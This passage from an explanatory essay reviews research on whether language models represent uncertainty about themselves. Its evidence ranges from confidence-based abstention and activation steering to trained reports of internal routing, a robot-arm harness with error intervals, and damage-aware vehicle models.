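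The models then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. It abstained more often when its confidence in the first round had been lower, and had a 50% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 77%. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of related text.

GPT-4o still made poor use of its confidence. It declined more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. If the confidence scores are roughly bell-shaped, answering the same number of questions, but only those with the highest confidence, would have raised accuracy above 90%.

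To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted its average over 25 low-confidence ones. The model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they added a multiple of this difference in the middle layers, and on 66.5% when they subtracted it. This is the same kind of evidence as PILCO's failure without its variance, because in both cases the researchers changed a measure of uncertainty and the behaviour changed.

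It is less certain that they changed the model's confidence. They had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may partly be a push away from the fifth option, abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from abstention to the real answers. But the model always picks the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same as abstaining less.

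The effect also depends on the model and the prompt. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. When they told Gemma to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it rarely did so until they tried 20 new wordings and chose one that worked. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Reports on internal states

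Language models can also predict some of their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained to do this can be more accurate than a different model trained on the same behaviour. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) reviews such findings and the reasons to doubt them. In one study, models had no special access to their own knowledge of language. More generally, an outside observer could often work out the same answers from the text alone.

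Geiping therefore trained models to report facts about their own computation that never appear in the text. Many current models have layers made up of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A model can be asked which expert in layer 17 the router ranked highest for the token "cat", and there is a definite answer. With 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Ordinary training doesn't include the model's own routing, so a model can't report it without this extra training. For each training example, the software takes the correct answer from the same computation that produces the model's reply. It gives less weight to examples where the answer is easy to guess from the word alone.

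The models learned to report the top expert, their likely next tokens and the entropy of their predictions, but not the top expert's share of the routing weight. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. A language model can therefore learn to report how uncertain it was at a particular word.

Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. One of his tests suggests that the comparison overstates the ability. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change which expert the router picks for identical text. In these cases, the trained model named one of the two likely experts but could not identify which one the router had picked. When he overrode the router, the reports stayed more accurate than chance, except when the new expert was chosen at random. A random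 expert is the hardest to guess from the text, so the models may largely have learned which experts go with which words. Overriding the router is also a harsh test, because the wrong expert can disrupt the computation that produces the report.

A robot uses a joint sensor's reading to help move its arm and may have to weigh it against a camera's, whereas the trained model's report on its routing serves only to answer a question. Training left most of the model's other behaviour unchanged, though it made the model somewhat less likely to claim the attributes of a human with a body.

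### The argument that language models are passive

A text-only model has no joints or sensors whose reliability it must estimate to act. If a robot relies on a faulty elbow sensor, its hand misses the cup it is reaching for. Nothing comparable happens to a network that predicts the next word of an existing document, because its prediction doesn't change the document.

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) builds a broader argument on this contrast. Its co-authors include Andy Clark and Karl Friston, leading advocates of the view that brains work by prediction. The paper argues that a living organism's model has to control the exchanges with the world that keep the organism alive. The model must therefore predict what the organism will sense when it acts, and every action tests those predictions. The paper calls the models that generative AI systems learn passive, and treats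 testing through action as essential to genuine understanding. The point about precision doesn't depend on this claim about understanding.

*Predictive Minds*, a paper from 2023, argues that language models fit active inference, except that they did not yet have a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. It gives reasons why this loop might soon close, and mentions greater self-awareness as a possible result. Many language models now act through tools. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message has changed its own next input, so this kind of use is less passive than training on documents.

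However, a system can receive the results of its actions without estimating how reliable those results are. The Columbia walking robot received the result of every command but had no measure of its own uncertainty. A tool-using model would come closer to having one if it learned, for example, that one search tool returns outdated pages a fifth of the time, and gave that tool's results less weight. Its tools might then count as a body, if a body is whatever turns commands into effects, as it is for RoboAda. They would be an unusual body, since a developer can replace all of them between tasks.

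### A body model for a language model to consult

A robot holding a pen takes commands for the position of its hand, but the ink comes out at the pen's tip. A language model may know how to write a 7 but not where the tip is. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with KnowBody, a harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, here a robot arm. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, plans the task and chooses the movements. Its weights are frozen, so nothing the robot does changes them. The harness stores a partial model of the body, which the vision-language model can query.

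One type of query converts a target for the pen tip into a target for the hand:

hand target = tip target − offset from hand to tip

If the pen points straight down and its tip is 12 cm below the hand, the hand must stop 12 cm above the paper. If the stored offset were 13 cm, the tip would stop 1 cm above the paper. Other queries return the direction to move the hand so that an object shifts a certain way in the wrist camera's image, or check whether the whole arm can follow a path.

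For fixed parts such as the fingers, the harness combines at least three independent measurements. It takes the median and sets an error interval based on how much they disagree and how accurate each one is. A query returns a value with whatever error estimate is available, or "unknown" if the data do not cover the case. The harness also uses these intervals to decide whether a rule learned from experience applies. Suppose a rule holds only when the gap between a finger and an apple is less than 5 mm:

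| Interval for the gap | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 mm | Yes |
| 4 to 7 mm | Unknown |
| 7 to 9 mm | No |

If the answer is unknown, the language model can request another view or a test movement. With precision weighting, the 4 to 7 mm estimate would still influence the result, whereas here it leaves the question unsettled.

The body model starts from one recording of the robot putting bread in a basket. If later evidence contradicts part of it, the harness can stop using that part at once. A replacement must pass a test on new movements and takes effect only in a later attempt. A correction can also change how earlier results should be interpreted. For example, an apple may have stayed still when the finger seemed to be 8 mm away. If the robot later learns that its finger is 3 mm longer than it had assumed, the gap was really 5 mm. The harness keeps the outcome, recalculates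 the gap and withholds any rule based on the old value until the revised rule passes a new test. The position of a held pen is stored separately because it changes with every grasp.

Lou and colleagues tested KnowBody on a real robot arm with GPT-6 as the planner and compared it with the same model in OpenAI's ordinary Codex harness. Each trial had a limit of 30 to 100 decisions, depending on the task.

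| Task | Successes with KnowBody | Successes with Codex | Mean decisions per success, KnowBody and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 15.3 and 27.0 |
| Push an apple onto a sheet of paper | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 20.7 and 25.0 |
| Write a digit | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 45.3 and 69.0 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 67.0 and none |

Overall, KnowBody succeeded in 12 of 16 trials and Codex in 4. If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur only about 1% of the time. Four trials per task are too few to show much about individual tasks.

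KnowBody could not learn from one attempt to the next in these trials. In a second experiment with learning switched on, the number of decisions fell by between 29% and 53%, depending on the task, from the first success to the fifth. The experiment had no comparison run with learning switched off, and the counts leave out failed attempts, so some of the fall may be due to luck.

The results support KnowBody as a whole, but they do not show how much its body model contributed. KnowBody also adds structured records and a separate check on whether each step has worked, and Lou and colleagues report no test with any of these parts removed. They also report no test with a damaged arm or a wrong body model. The error intervals may have helped a great deal or hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for RoboAda, and found that its uncertainty mattered mainly when the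 body had not changed.

The uncertainty is also in the harness rather than in the language model, which receives "unknown" as text. Whether the system models itself depends on where one draws its boundary, as with the Berlin football robots. The arm, harness and language model together are designed to have embodied self-precision, which the language model alone lacks.

### Damage described in words

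A written description of damage can also inform a model of how a robot moves. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* applies this to vehicles. A small language model turns the description into a list of numbers. "Broken axle" and "snapped half-shaft" are different words for faults with the same effect on motion, so training moves the numbers for each description closer to those for the movements recorded with that damage. A second network uses the description's numbers, the last two seconds of driving and the planned commands to predict the vehicle's motion over the next half-second.

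In simulation, the method's mean squared error was 0.50, compared with 1.59 for a similar network that was trained only on undamaged vehicles and received no description. But the method also did better on undamaged vehicles, with 0.45 against 1.38, so the descriptions probably explain only part of the difference. Swapping the descriptions tests their effect more directly. For a vehicle with a broken axle, the error was 0.28 with the correct description and 0.29 with one of an undamaged vehicle. For a vehicle that had been dropped from a height, incorrect descriptions raised the error from 0.31 to between 0.37 and 0.39. Recent driving evidently provides most of the information the network needs. The researchers also removed a wheel or the foam from a tyre on a physical one-tenth-scale vehicle, and their method predicted most aspects of its motion better than three alternatives.

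The vehicle doesn't detect the damage itself. In simulation, the description of the damage comes from the simulator's data, and on a real vehicle a separate monitoring system would have to supply it. The network outputs a single prediction without a variance and has no estimate of how reliable the description is. Training has in effect given the description little weight, but the network can't lower that weight further when the monitor becomes unreliable.

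### A wheeled robot that had to guess what it was

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to work out what kind of body it had. They connected it to a wheeled robot and gave it camera images, position, speed, acceleration and the distance to nearby obstacles. The prompt avoided technical words such as "sensor". At each step, the model received a summary of its earlier guesses and guessed what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it.

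The model first called itself a "static sensing unit" and later a mobile indoor robot. Without the camera, it often mistook itself for a hovering drone. A separate instance of the same model scored the guesses from 0 to 5. The average scores were 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings.

These scores are hard to trust. The model estimated the robot's length at 24 cm when it was 54 cm, and its height at 34 cm when it was under 23 cm. Its errors across the three dimensions ranged from 41% to 56%, yet the guesses still scored more than 3 out of 5. The same model made and judged the guesses, and the study used only one robot. The study also describes its data inconsistently. It reports 657 observations in three and a half minutes, but at one observation per second they would take almost eleven minutes.

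The design also lacks most of what a test of self-knowledge needs. Standard mapping software drove the robot, so the model's answers had no effect on the sensor data it received next, and it had no movements of its own to learn to recognise. Another model could have guessed from the same data what kind of machine had recorded them. The result is closer to identifying an object from its sensor data than to the step towards artificial selfhood that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe. The prompt also required an estimate every time and did not allow "unknown", so the study could not show whether the model could accurately report its uncertainty about its body.

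### Which claim the evidence supports

The claim "Language models lack embodied self-precision" could mean that they have no body, that they have no uncertainty about themselves, or that any such uncertainty does not affect what they do.

| | Text-only models of Kumaran and colleagues | Geiping's trained models | Gemini on a wheeled robot | KnowBody, including its harness | Vehicle model with damage descriptions |
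|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Partly, whether its answers are right | No, its own internal states | Yes, its type, size and movement | Yes, the geometry and motion of its arm | Yes, how a damaged vehicle moves |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Yes, as confidence | Partly, it can report its entropy | None reported | Yes, as error intervals and "unknown" | No |
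| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes, it affects whether the model answers | None shown | No | Yes by design, but without a separate test | No |
| Does it predict its own precision? | Partly, it rates its answers but not incoming signals | No | No | No | No |

Text-only language models have no body, but a model that controls an arm does, even though it may still depend on other software to represent the arm.

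It is harder to settle whether language models are uncertain about themselves. A model that gives an 80% probability that a particular person won an award seems uncertain about the award, just as a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 80% is expressing doubt about the weather, not herself. Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence from a second measure, in which the model saw its own answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right. This rating helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the first measure, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It concerns the model's own performance, but another model could rate the same answer. The entropy reports are more clearly about the model itself, though Geiping had to train the models to give them. Together, these results make it hard to maintain that language models have no uncertainty about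 themselves.

The steering experiment is the best evidence that this uncertainty influences a model's behavior. Even if the researchers changed more than confidence, the results from GPT-4o also suggest an influence. But both findings are about whether a model gives an answer. They do not show that it predicts how reliable its next input will be and weights that input accordingly, as expected precision requires. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the original claim: text-only models lack embodied self-precision because their uncertainty is not about a body.
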